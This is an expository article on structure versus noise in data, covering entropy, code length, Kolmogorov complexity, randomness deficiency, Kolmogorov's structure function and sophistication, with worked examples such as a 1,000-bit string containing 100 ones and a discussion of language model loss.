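# Structure as deviation from noise: what there is to learn in data

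## Entropy, code length and the idea of structure as what is not noise

Structure as deviation from noise is the idea that a learner (a person, a compression program, a neural network) can learn from data only what distinguishes it from unstructured randomness. For example, a thousand letters of English help a good deal in predicting the next letter, but a thousand fair coin flips don't help in predicting the next flip. The idea has no single author, and versions of it appear in information theory, linguistics, pure mathematics and machine learning, with varying definitions of "structure". Noise is the part of the data that a given observer cannot predict or compress, so what counts as noise depends on the observer. Structure is regularity that a model can express and then use to predict or compress the data.

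Information theory makes this exact by counting bits.

### Code length and entropy

Suppose a source emits A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C and D with probability 1/8 each. A fixed-length code uses two bits for every symbol. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 reduces the average to 1.75 bits per symbol. This is a prefix code, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the stream into symbols without separators.

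These lengths follow a rule: an outcome of probability p costs log2(1/p) bits. That quantity is the outcome's surprisal, and the average surprisal of a source is its entropy:

H(P) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x))

No prefix code can do better on average. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) traces this to the Kraft inequality, under which a prefix code with word lengths l1, l2, … exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−l) over all the words is at most 1. Short words are therefore scarce, since a one-bit word uses up half of the allowed total and a two-bit word uses a quarter. The best achievable average length lies between H and H + 1. The excess over H, at most one bit, comes from rounding word lengths to whole numbers, and it becomes negligible per symbol when the sender encodes a long message as a single unit.

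Conversely, any set of code lengths that uses the whole budget defines probabilities q = 2^(−l). Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing predictions, which is why a good predictor is also a good compressor.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon described a subject who guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and got 89 of 129 right. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess, keeping only the letters the subject had missed. The reduced text loses no information, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could restore the original from it. Replacing the twins with two copies of a computer model gives a working compression scheme, in which the sender transmits only corrections.

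### What a language model's loss consists of

Predictions are usually somewhat wrong. If symbols come from a distribution P while the code suits another distribution Q, each symbol costs log2(1/q) bits, and the average splits in two:

Σ p log2(1/q) = Σ p log2(1/p) + Σ p log2(p/q)

The sum of p log2(1/p) is the entropy again. The sum of p log2(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is the average number of extra bits per symbol from using the wrong code. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. In the four-symbol example, a predictor that treats all the symbols as equally likely needs 2 bits per symbol, of which 1.75 are entropy and 0.25 are divergence. A predictor with the ranking backwards (1/2 for D, 1/4 for C, 1/8 each for A and B) needs 2.625 bits per symbol, more than the predictor that treats them as equally likely.

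A language model is such a predictor. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of log(1/q) over the tokens that actually came next. The loss is therefore the entropy of the text, given the context, plus the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interpreted the loss in this way for models of images, video and mathematical problems. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy depends on the data alone. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the divergence as going to zero if training succeeds. With the context held fixed, everything a model learns about its training distribution reduces the KL divergence.

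A training log, however, contains only the sum. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) treats a model's average code length as an upper bound on the entropy of real text, so the entropy could be lower than the loss by an unknown amount. Researchers estimate that amount by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a loss of 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, both with 512 bytes of context, and extrapolates from released models to a floor of 0.593. If that floor is right, Kimi-K2-Base is within 0.045 bits per byte of the best possible prediction at that context length. But the floor is a working assumption, and the paper varies it between 0.593 and 0.638 to see how much the results depend on it.

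The floor also varies with context length. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data in 1990 as implying that the entropy per letter keeps falling towards zero as context grows. Text that counts as noise given 500 characters of context may be predictable given 10,000.

### The complexity of a single string

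Entropy is a property of a source, and someone with a single file usually has no source to examine. Andrey Kolmogorov complained, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams but that it is unclear how to apply them to a novel. In the 1960s he, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that doesn't require probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

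The choice of programming language changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a constant. Putting a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, in front of any Java program turns it into a LISP description of the same string. The shortest LISP description is therefore longer than the shortest Java description by at most a constant that depends on the translator and not on the string. The same holds in the other direction. This constant can be large relative to the description of a forty-character string, but it matters little for long files.

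A worse problem is that no program can compute K. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. If the search program, including the part that computes K, is shorter than a billion bits, it describes that string in fewer bits than the string's complexity, which is a contradiction. (If the program is longer, a higher threshold gives the same contradiction.) In practice, a compression program gives an upper limit on K, but there is no general method for showing that nothing shorter exists.

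Entropy and average Kolmogorov complexity are close when the source's distribution is simple. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a computable source's outputs is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. The gap can be large when the distribution is complicated. For example, a source that always emits the same intricate string has zero entropy, but the string may need a very long program.

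### Three files

Three files each contain a million characters stored at eight bits per character, so each file is eight million bits long. The first repeats a single letter, the second contains English prose, and the third records eight million fair coin flips.

The repeated file compresses to a short program, "print this letter a million times." The number takes about 30 bits in a standard self-delimiting code, and the rest of the program has a small, fixed length. A learner finds out which letter it is and how long the run lasts, and there is little left to learn after the first dozen or so characters.

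English takes about one bit per character to encode. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran the language model Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit and found 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, so the English file shrinks to roughly a million bits. To decode it, the receiver must already have the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up far more space than the file. A learner can take a correspondingly large amount from the prose: spelling, vocabulary, grammar, how stories go and some facts. Much of this also carries over to the next English file.

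The coin flips don't compress, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Among all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(−20), under one in a million, have a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. A learner with enough memory could store all eight million flips, but this would not help it predict flip 8,000,001. The only thing it could learn that applies to new flips is that heads and tails are equally likely.

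### Redundancy, departures from randomness, and Tao's dichotomy

Shannon's redundancy is the oldest quantitative version of the idea. It measures how far the statistical structure of a language constrains its text. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, Shannon started from 4.76 bits per character, the entropy if all 27 are equally likely. Letter frequencies bring this down to 4.03 bits, pairs of letters to 3.32, and triples to 3.1. Tables of longer combinations did not exist, so he turned to human guessers. With about a hundred characters of context, their guesses put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and Shannon set the redundancy at roughly 75 per cent. (Zhong and colleagues credit him with 80, which comes from rounding the entropy to one bit.) The lower limit holds strictly only for an ideal guesser, and Shannon used rough calculations to argue that it also holds for human ones.

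In the lecture *Language and information*, the linguist Zellig Harris described phonemes as a departure from randomness in sounds, words as a departure from randomness in phonemes, and so on upward, with each step making an identifiable contribution to the total redundancy. He pointed out that information theorists had studied the total and ignored how the contributions relate to each other. He also held that most kinds of constraint in a language add redundancy without adding substantive information. The two exceptions, in his view, are which words require which others and how likely particular combinations are. Harris may or may not have picked the right two, but he had noticed that a departure from randomness is made up of different kinds of constraint, which Shannon's percentage combines into a single figure.

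Mathematicians have turned the pairing of structure with randomness into a method of proof. *The dichotomy between structure and randomness* (Tao, 2006) contrasts structured objects, such as periodic sets, with pseudorandom ones, a term it uses loosely for objects that do not correlate with any structured object. One can build a set containing a hundredth of the whole numbers by taking every multiple of 100, by keeping each number with probability 1/100, or by keeping each even number with probability 1/50. The third set combines structure, because it contains only even numbers, with randomness, because chance determines which even numbers it contains. Tao's structure theorem generalises this example by splitting every object into a structured object plus a pseudorandom error. The theorem has many versions because the definitions of the two parts change from problem to problem. In Tao's main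 example, which concerns evenly spaced runs of numbers inside a set, the definition of "structured" depends on the length of the run being sought.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Structure of Data and Machine Learning* (2022) put this in Kolmogorov's terms. Given a string x, Fortnow looks for the largest set S containing x for which K(x) is close to K(S) + log2|S|. That sum is the length of a two-part description, which first describes the set and then identifies x within it. S is the structure, and x is a random element of S. Fortnow describes machine learning as trying to find S from examples. In his view, an image generator has in effect learned the set of reasonable images, and German and Japanese are random examples of a natural language. He offers this as an interpretation and doesn't prove that trained networks find sets with this property. Because K is uncomputable, there is also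 no general way to check whether a given S is the right one.

### Distance from uniform, or content of the model

The word "structure" has been used for two different quantities. The first is distance from uniform randomness, the number of bits that regularity saves compared with treating every symbol as equally likely. For a source with V possible symbols, it equals log2(V) − H(P), which is the KL divergence from P to the uniform distribution. Redundancy is this quantity expressed as a percentage. For an individual string, the matching quantity is its randomness deficiency. The second is the content of the model that explains the data, as in Fortnow's S or the itemised constraints in Harris's account. Grünwald and Vitányi mean this second quantity when they describe a statistic that extracts the meaningful information from the data and leaves the remainder as accidental noise. In machine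 learning, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of structural content, as distinct from random content, for observers with limited computation.

The three files come out in a different order depending on which quantity one uses.

| File | Bits saved, out of 8 million | What the model has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| One letter repeated | nearly all | a letter and a count |
| English prose | about 7 million | spelling, vocabulary, grammar, much else |
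| Coin flips | none | "heads and tails are equally likely" |

A file of one repeated letter is the most structured possible if we measure structure by distance from uniform, but if we measure it by the content of the model, the file ranks at the bottom with coin flips, far below English. Distance from uniform also depends on the choice of alphabet. If English has an entropy of one bit per character, it is 7 bits per character from uniform over 256 byte values but less than 4 from uniform over Shannon's 27 characters, even though the text and what a reader could learn from it are the same.

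"What there is to learn" can refer to either quantity. Distance from uniform is the most that prediction can improve over blind guessing, and model content is how much a learner must acquire to get that improvement. It is a mistake to infer one from the other. For example, if a file contains four million coin flips followed by an exact copy of them, the redundant half gives a saving of four million bits, but the only structure to learn is that the sequence repeats.

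## Measuring how far a string departs from randomness

Distance from uniform randomness is simple to define for a source with known probabilities but harder to define for an individual string, because a fair coin gives every string of the same length the same probability. A hundred heads in a row has probability 2^(−100), and so does any specific jumbled sequence of a hundred tosses.

### Why probability alone cannot single out a sequence

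Vitányi's *Randomness* illustrates the difficulty with a wager. A man offers bets on a coin he claims is fair, and it comes up heads a hundred times. When his opponent objects, the man answers that this sequence was as likely as any other. Probability theory gives the opponent no answer to this after the event. The opponent could have protected himself beforehand with a side bet on a hundred heads, but he would also have needed side bets on other patterned sequences, such as 1010… and the binary digits of π.

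Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested in the early nineteenth century that people are surprised by the class a sequence belongs to. Irregular sequences vastly outnumber those in which an observer can easily see a rule, so getting any member of the smaller class is remarkable. Laplace did not define what makes a sequence regular.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) gives a less obvious case, which Gács credits to Leonid Levin. A ruling party wins 99-point-something per cent of the vote in thirty consecutive elections, and in every second election the digit after the point matches the corresponding digit of π. If the elections were fair, those digits should be close to uniform. A government that claims they were fair must then accept any bet that is fair under that claim, including one that pays 10^15 dollars for a dollar if all fifteen digits agree with π. But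 nobody would have thought of π before the first election. According to Gács, Kolmogorov's solution was to place all the simple bets in advance, where "simple" means having a short description. Few descriptions are short, so a single dollar can cover them all and still win an enormous amount on a regular outcome.

### Tests that a program can carry out

Richard von Mises tried in 1919 to define random sequences by the failure of gambling systems. In his definition, the frequency of ones in an infinite sequence must converge to a limit, and no admissible rule for choosing which bits to bet on may pick out a subsequence with a different limit. The definition is too weak if the admissible rules are the computable ones, which are the natural choice. Vitányi reports that some sequences then satisfy the definition even though a program not much longer than log2(n) bits can print their first n bits.

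Demanding more tests leads to the opposite problem. If a random sequence has to pass every test that coin flips pass with probability one, no sequence qualifies, because each one fails the test "differs from this particular sequence", which all the others pass.

Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, escaped both problems by admitting every test that a program can carry out and no others. For finite strings, such a test gives each string x a level d(x) and meets two conditions:

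- a program can eventually confirm that a string has reached a given level, if it has;
- among strings of length n, at most a fraction 2^(−m) reach level m or higher.

If a string reaches level m, we can reject the hypothesis that a fair coin produced it at a significance level of 2^(−m). One simple test counts the zeros at the start of a string. Another counts how many odd positions in a row, starting from the first bit, hold a one. In both tests, each further level fixes one more bit, which halves the number of strings that qualify.

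There are infinitely many of these tests, but one of them is universal, meaning that its level is never more than a constant below the level any other test gives. Up to a constant, this universal level is the number of bits by which a program can shorten the string, given its length. If a string of length n reaches level m on some test, at most 2^(n−m) strings of that length do. A program can list them by running the test, and the string's position in the list takes n − m bits to write down. The string is therefore compressible by about m bits, minus a constant for the length of the test's program. Conversely, "compressible by m bits" is itself a valid test, because few enough strings can be shortened that much.

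*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) shows that a long string is compressible if its first half is all zeros, if it is a palindrome, or if it has markedly fewer zeros than ones. To produce a palindrome, a program needs only half of the palindrome's bits and a fixed instruction to mirror them.

For infinite sequences, the distinction between random and non-random is sharp. Levin and Claus Schnorr independently characterized it by program length, as *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) recounts. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when, for some constant c, the Kolmogorov complexity of its first n bits is at least n − c for every n. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. Without that requirement no sequence would qualify, because the length of some initial segments encodes their own first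 bits, so a program can omit those bits. Coin flips produce a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability one. For a finite string, randomness is a matter of degree, since it would be absurd for flipping one bit to make a random string non-random.

### Randomness deficiency and the counting argument

The degree in question is the randomness deficiency of an n-bit string:

δ(x) = n − K(x)

K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014) traces randomness deficiency to Martin-Löf's paper, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls it randomness discrepancy. The deficiency can fall slightly below zero because a self-delimiting program for a patternless string must encode the string's length as well as its bits.

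Large deficiencies are rare, as a counting argument shows. Self-delimiting programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most 1. Each program of n − c bits or fewer contributes at least 2^(−(n−c)) to that sum. Longer programs also contribute, so there are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs of n − c bits or fewer. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^c has a deficiency of c or more. At least 93 per cent of strings therefore have a deficiency below 4 bits, and at least 99.9 per cent have one below 10 bits.

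This makes the deficiency a significance test against pure chance. If someone shows that a string has a program 30 bits shorter than itself, either the string did not come from a fair coin or an event with a probability below one in a billion has occurred. The test also provides a reply to the man with the hundred heads, because his opponent has to fix only the programming language in advance, not the pattern. In Gács's betting terms, a fair casino must accept a one-dollar bet that pays 2^δ(x) dollars, since the average payout is at most one dollar.

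Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's expectation that description lengths in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small for *War and Peace*, his example, but large for a string of 1,000 bits. Levin's thirty elections show the problem on a small scale. Fifteen digits of π amount to about 50 bits, and six characters of ordinary program text take up 48, so a program that computes π would probably take up more bits than it saved. With three hundred elections, the saving would be about 500 bits. The choice of language doesn't affect the significance bound, which holds separately for every language and for any self-delimiting code that the tester chooses before seeing the data.

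### A thousand bits with a hundred ones

A 1,000-bit string with 100 ones in random places takes 1,000 bits to write out in full. A shorter description gives the number of ones and then the string's position in a list of all 1,000-bit strings with that many ones.

The number of ones lies between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes log2(1001), or about 10 bits. There are C(1000, 100) ways to place 100 ones among 1,000 positions, so specifying the arrangement takes log2 C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, which is 526 fewer than the string's 1,000. The string therefore departs from randomness by about 526 bits, minus a small constant for the decoding program.

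The probability of a saving this large under a fair coin is below 2^(−526), or roughly 10^(−158). Ordinary statistics gives the same figure. A fair coin gives exactly 100 ones in 1,000 flips with probability C(1000, 100)/2^1000, which is about 2^(−536). Someone who chose the number 100 only after seeing the string should multiply this by 1,001, because they could have chosen any of the 1,001 possible counts, and the result is about 2^(−526). The 10 bits used to encode the count are the usual statistical penalty for picking a hypothesis after looking at the data.

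Gács builds a Martin-Löf test on the same regularity. Its level is n(1 − h(p)) − log2(n + 1), where p is the fraction of ones and h(p) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. For this string the level is 521 bits. This is 5 bits lower than the figure from the description above, because the test codes each position separately with probability p, while the description relies on there being exactly 100 ones.

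A program shorter than 474 bits might exist if the positions of the ones happened to follow some rule. This is unlikely when the ones are in random places. By the same counting as before, fewer than one in a million of the strings with 100 ones has a program 20 bits shorter than 464.

The description saves nothing on a typical string of coin flips. With 500 ones, it takes about 1,005 bits, five more than the string itself, and it saves bits only when there are fewer than 460 ones or more than 540. But an even split is itself a regularity. A program that could assume an even split would need only 995 bits for the positions of the ones, and Vitányi points out that for this reason no string of maximal complexity has almost exactly as many zeros as ones. This saving grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

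### Departures from other distributions

Nothing confines the method to fair coins. For any computable distribution P, Gács defines the deficiency of x as

log2(1/P(x)) − K(x)

The deficiency of a string x under a distribution P is the code length that P assigns to x minus the length of the shortest program for x. For n fair coin flips, P(x) is 2^(−n), so the deficiency is n − K(x). The counting bound also holds for other distributions, so a string drawn from P has a deficiency above c with probability less than 2^(−c). *Algorithmic Chaos* explains that when P is uniform over a finite set, a string with a small deficiency has every simple property that holds for nearly all members of the set.

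The same string with 100 ones has a deficiency of about zero when compared with a coin that lands on one a tenth of the time. Its code length under that coin is 469 bits, and its shortest program is also around 470 bits long. The string is therefore typical of the biased coin, although a fair coin would almost never produce a string like it.

A string of 1,000 zeros is the most probable outcome of this biased coin, but it isn't a typical one. A code based on the coin's probabilities uses 152 bits for it, while a program needs about 10 bits for the length and a few fixed instructions, so the deficiency is around 140 bits. However probable a string is, it is random with respect to a distribution only if no description of it is much shorter than the distribution's own code for it.

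The extreme case is the distribution that gives each string x a weight of 2^(−K(x)). No program can compute it, and every string has a deficiency of zero under it. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses this distribution to interpret the deficiency relative to P as a likelihood ratio, which compares P with a fixed alternative that gives high weight to any string with a short description.

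### What a compressor can prove

Because K is uncomputable, there is no general way to compute a string's deficiency. As Gács notes, one can approximate K from above by running all programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but an observer cannot tell when it has.

Practical compressors are one-sided in the same way. If a compressor shortens a file by c bits, the file has a deficiency of at least c, less the length of the decompressor, which proves that the file has structure. If the file doesn't shrink, this shows only that it lacks the regularities the compressor was built to exploit. Its true deficiency could be anything up to nearly its full length.

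The digits of π are the standard example of structure that a file compressor misses. Vitányi mentions that statistical surveys of the digits have found no significant deviation from randomness, so a compressor that looks for repeated passages and uneven symbol frequencies finds no patterns to use. A million digits, packed as tightly as ten equally likely symbols allow, fill about 3.32 million bits, and such a compressor should leave them at about that size. (If each digit is stored as an eight-bit text character, the file will shrink by more than half, but only because that format wastes space.) Yet a short program computes π, and specifying where it should stop takes only about 20 more bits. The deficiency is over three million bits, and the compressor detects none of it. Pseudorandom generators are designed to produce output that defeats compressors in the same way.

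Champernowne's sequence, 123456789101112…, is made by writing the positive integers in order, yet in the long run every block of digits occurs in it exactly as often as expected by chance. Tests based on long-run block frequencies therefore cannot detect its pattern, whereas better statistics might still find one in the digits of π.

Mathematical proof can't show that any particular long string is close to incompressible either, even though nearly all of them are. Vitányi's argument uses the same kind of search that shows K to be uncomputable. If a formal system could prove that a string far longer than the system's own description was incompressible, a short program could search for that proof and print the string, thereby compressing it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts the limit on the string's length at often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

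### A thousand zeros

The objection about the file of one repeated letter also applies to the deficiency. A string of 1,000 zeros departs further from randomness than English text of the same length, yet holds almost nothing to learn. The description by counting takes only the 10 bits needed to say that there are no ones, because only one string fits, so the departure is about 990 bits. An English sentence of 125 characters also fills 1,000 bits in an ordinary text file, but it carries about one bit of information per character, so its departure is at most around 875 bits.

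Choosing a different distribution for the comparison doesn't fix this. Relative to a source that emits only zeros, the string of a thousand zeros has a deficiency of about zero. That makes it typical of the source but doesn't show whether the source was complicated. The content of the model is a separate quantity. For the string with 100 ones, it is a single number, the count of ones, which takes 10 bits and saves 526. For the thousand zeros, the count is 0, and the same 10 bits save 990.

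## Splitting a string into a regular part and a random part

Measuring the content of a model requires a rule for which bits of a string's description belong to the model and which are noise. Kolmogorov proposed one in 1974 but published only a few lines about it, so *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2013) relies partly on other researchers' recollections. One of them, the information theorist Thomas Cover, remembered spending many hours trying to understand why Kolmogorov had approached the problem this way.

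### Kolmogorov's structure function

In Kolmogorov's scheme, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. For example, the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones is a model of any string in it. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. As in Fortnow's version, the two-part code for x has length K(S) + log2|S|, where the second term is the number of bits needed to specify x's position in the list. The code can't be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, because the two parts together amount to a program for x.

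The program that describes a set has to halt. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) point out in *Algorithmic statistics* that, without this requirement, the set of all strings that have a program of at most k bits would be a good explanation of every string of complexity k. A short program can list this set by running all those programs in parallel and printing each new string as it appears, but it can never determine that the list is complete, because some of the programs might still be running.

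The structure function of x comes from repeating one search:

1. Set a limit α on the complexity of the model.
2. Among all the sets that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α, find the smallest.
3. Record the logarithm of its size, which is h(α) = min { log2|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.
4. Raise α and search again.

For an n-bit string, the curve starts near n, because a model described in almost no bits can only be the set of all n-bit strings. It reaches zero when α is about K(x), which is enough to describe the set that contains only x. In between, it falls by at least one bit for every bit added to α, up to logarithmic terms, because we can always split a set into 2^s equal pieces and use s bits to name the piece that contains x. This shortens the position by s bits and leaves the total unchanged. Where the curve falls faster, a bit added to the model removes more than one bit from the position, so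 the model has captured a regularity.

As α grows, the length of the shortest two-part code therefore falls until it reaches K(x), then stays flat. The simplest model at which it reaches K(x) is the minimal sufficient statistic. The term comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. *Meaningful Information* (Vitányi, 2006) quotes him as asking that a statistic summarise all the relevant information in a sample. Along the flat part of the curve, increasing the model's complexity only moves random bits from the position into the model.

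### Four models of one string

The string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones in random places illustrates this split. The table applies when the string's length is known, and it leaves out the few fixed instructions that every program needs.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| strings with at most 125 ones | 3 | 539 | 542 |
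| strings with exactly 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| this string alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

Three bits are enough to state which eighth of the range from 0 to 1,000 contains the number of ones, and they shorten the position by 461 bits. Seven more bits give the exact count and shorten the position by another 75. After that, each further bit shortens it by only one. For example, a model could consist of the strings with 100 ones whose position in the list begins with the same 100 bits as this one's. Describing that model would take 110 bits and leave 364 for the rest of the position, again 474 in total, and the extra 100 bits in the model would be pure noise.

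The string's structure is thus about 10 bits and its random part about 464 bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) uses the same kind of model, in which a program encodes the string's length and then the number of ones. The set containing only the string is also a sufficient statistic, because its total description is equally short, but it isn't the minimal one.

Kolmogorov's procedure searches for small sets and short codes, but we want a model in which the string x is a typical member. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at any limit on model complexity, the model with the shortest two-part code is also one in which x is as typical as that limit allows, up to logarithmic terms. This is useful because a program can approach the shortest two-part code from above, finding shorter codes as it runs, while no program can steadily approach the best attainable typicality.

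Typicality alone doesn't identify the structure. Vereshchagin and Shen take a random n-bit string x and the set of all n-bit strings, then remove from the set a random string y unrelated to x. The string x is still a typical member of the remaining set, but describing that set takes about n bits, all of which specify y.

### Sophistication

The complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic is the string's sophistication, a term that Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s. With sets as models, the definition is

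soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log2|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The slack c allows two-part codes slightly longer than the shortest program. Some slack is necessary because changing the programming language can change K(x) by up to a constant.

A string of coin flips has a sophistication of about zero, because the set of all strings already gives the shortest code. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Koppel's observation that a random string has an empty description of structure, so its sophistication is low even though its complexity is high. A string of a thousand zeros has a sophistication of at most 10 bits, which encode the number of zeros. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, although randomness deficiency is near its minimum for the coin flips and near its maximum for the zeros.

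The model can contain more than a count. In Vitányi's example, the data are a series of observations of the planets, the model contains the laws of gravity and their parameters, and the remaining bits record measurement error. His models are total functions, which are programs that produce an output for every input. The second part of the code is the input for which the function outputs the data. Sets, probability distributions and total functions all give the same sophistication up to logarithmic terms.

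The split between the two parts can still be odd. Vitányi also considers a string made of the pair "10" repeated thirteen times. He puts the repeating pattern in the model and treats the number 13 as the random part, as if an observer had stopped recording at an arbitrary moment.

A string may also have structure at several levels. Vereshchagin and Vitányi mention a painting whose meaning lies in the image, so the brush strokes count as accidental detail. Someone trying to identify the painter would want a more complex model that includes the brush strokes. The structure function covers both levels because it gives the best model at every complexity, whereas sophistication gives only the point at which nothing compressible remains.

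The 10 bits of structure in the common example deserve some suspicion because they are no larger than the error the theory allows. Most theorems about sophistication hold only up to a multiple of log2(n), which is about 10 for a string of 1,000 bits. The figure also grows with the length of the string. A million flips of the same biased coin would need 20 bits for the count, even though the coin is no more complicated. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) raises this as a weakness, noting that sophistication grows without limit, like log N, in rather simple situations.

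### Effective complexity and logical depth

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed much the same quantity, called effective complexity, in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). They treat an object as a typical member of an ensemble, which is a collection of possible objects with probabilities. The total information is the length of the ensemble's description plus the ensemble's entropy. Effective complexity is the length of the description alone, for an ensemble that keeps the total small. For the string with 100 ones, a suitable ensemble is 1,000 flips of a coin that lands on one a tenth of the time. Its entropy is 469 bits, and the effective complexity is the few bits needed to state the coin's bias. Gell-Mann accepted that the result depends on which regularities an investigator considers important, so a single object can have several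 effective complexities. Vitányi regarded the idea as a popular version of sophistication that still needed a formal treatment.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from *Logical depth and physical complexity* (1988), measures time instead of bits. A string is deep if every program close to the shortest one takes many steps to print it. Coin flips are shallow because a program that copies them out is close to the shortest and runs quickly. A thousand zeros are also shallow. A string can be deep without being very sophisticated if a short program prints it after a very long calculation. For example, if a 200-bit program runs for a trillion steps and prints a million bits, the output may be very deep, but its sophistication is at most about 200 bits, because a program of about that length can describe the set containing only that output. However, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a result that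 the running time of the optimal program grows faster than any computable function of the sophistication, so highly sophisticated strings are always extremely deep.

### Why nobody can exhibit a highly sophisticated string

Highly sophisticated strings exist. Vereshchagin and Shen show that, up to logarithmic terms, every curve that has a short description and falls by at least one bit per bit of model complexity is the structure function of some string. Two strings can therefore have the same length and Kolmogorov complexity but quite different structure.

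Antistochastic strings are at the far extreme. One with 1,000 bits and a complexity of 474 would match the common example in both length and complexity. But its curve would fall by only one bit for each bit added to the model, from 1,000 to about 526, and would drop to zero only when the model described the whole string. No partial model shortens the total description, so all 474 bits are structure. Any 474 bits of the string are enough to restore the rest, given a logarithmic amount of extra information.

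The existence proof collects all sufficiently small sets that programs of up to α bits can list, then takes the first string that none of these sets contains. By construction, no simple model fits this string. Yet the string can be described in only about α bits, because it is enough to specify which of the programs runs longest before halting. Once that program finishes, no further sets can appear. However, no general method can find the longest-running program, since that would require knowing which programs never halt.

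Even someone who guessed such a string correctly couldn't prove that its sophistication was high. Sophistication is never more than a constant above K(x), because the set containing only x always qualifies as a model. A proof that a particular string has a sophistication above some large number would therefore also prove that its Kolmogorov complexity is nearly as large. Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which also limits the incompressibility proofs in the previous section, rules out such proofs beyond a few thousand bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* contrasts that limit with the terabytes of information in frontier AI models. Nobody can prove that a library of English has a sophistication of millions of bits, although it may well have.

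Flipping a coin can get around the theorem for incompressible strings, but not for sophisticated ones. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a fixed program with access to coin flips has a probability of only about 2^(−α), up to a factor polynomial in the string's length, of producing a string that lacks a good model of about α bits. Kolmogorov questioned whether strings without a simple good model occur in nature.

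By the same mathematics, a source's typical outputs have a sophistication not much greater than the length of the source's description. High sophistication in English text would have to come from a complicated source, because a short program would hardly ever produce it by chance. A complicated source is plausible for a language with a long history and many speakers.

### Underfitting and overfitting

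Chaitin's theorem limits what anyone can prove about sophistication. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, in *The problem of Sophistication*, argue that the quantity itself is badly defined. They require that a measure of structure change by at most a constant when the reference machine (in effect, the programming language) changes, just as Kolmogorov complexity K(x) does. They also require that it measure structural information, and that neither its value nor its distance from K(x) have an upper limit.

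The most direct proposals take the shortest program for x, which consists of the code for some Turing machine followed by that machine's input, and count the length of the code as structure. They fail because a reference machine may use very long codes for other machines. In the slides' example, a machine that would normally take 400 bits to describe needs a code too long to store in the observable universe. This hardly affects Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can switch to a more efficient machine using a fixed number of extra bits. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) uses the name "nickname problem" for the general difficulty that the index of a Turing machine doesn't reflect how much information the model contains.

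The definition of soph_c avoids that problem by measuring the model by its own Kolmogorov complexity, but the slack c still causes a problem. Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose total description length is within c bits of K(x), so changing a total by a few bits can move a model across the cut-off. The smallest qualifying model may then have a completely different size.

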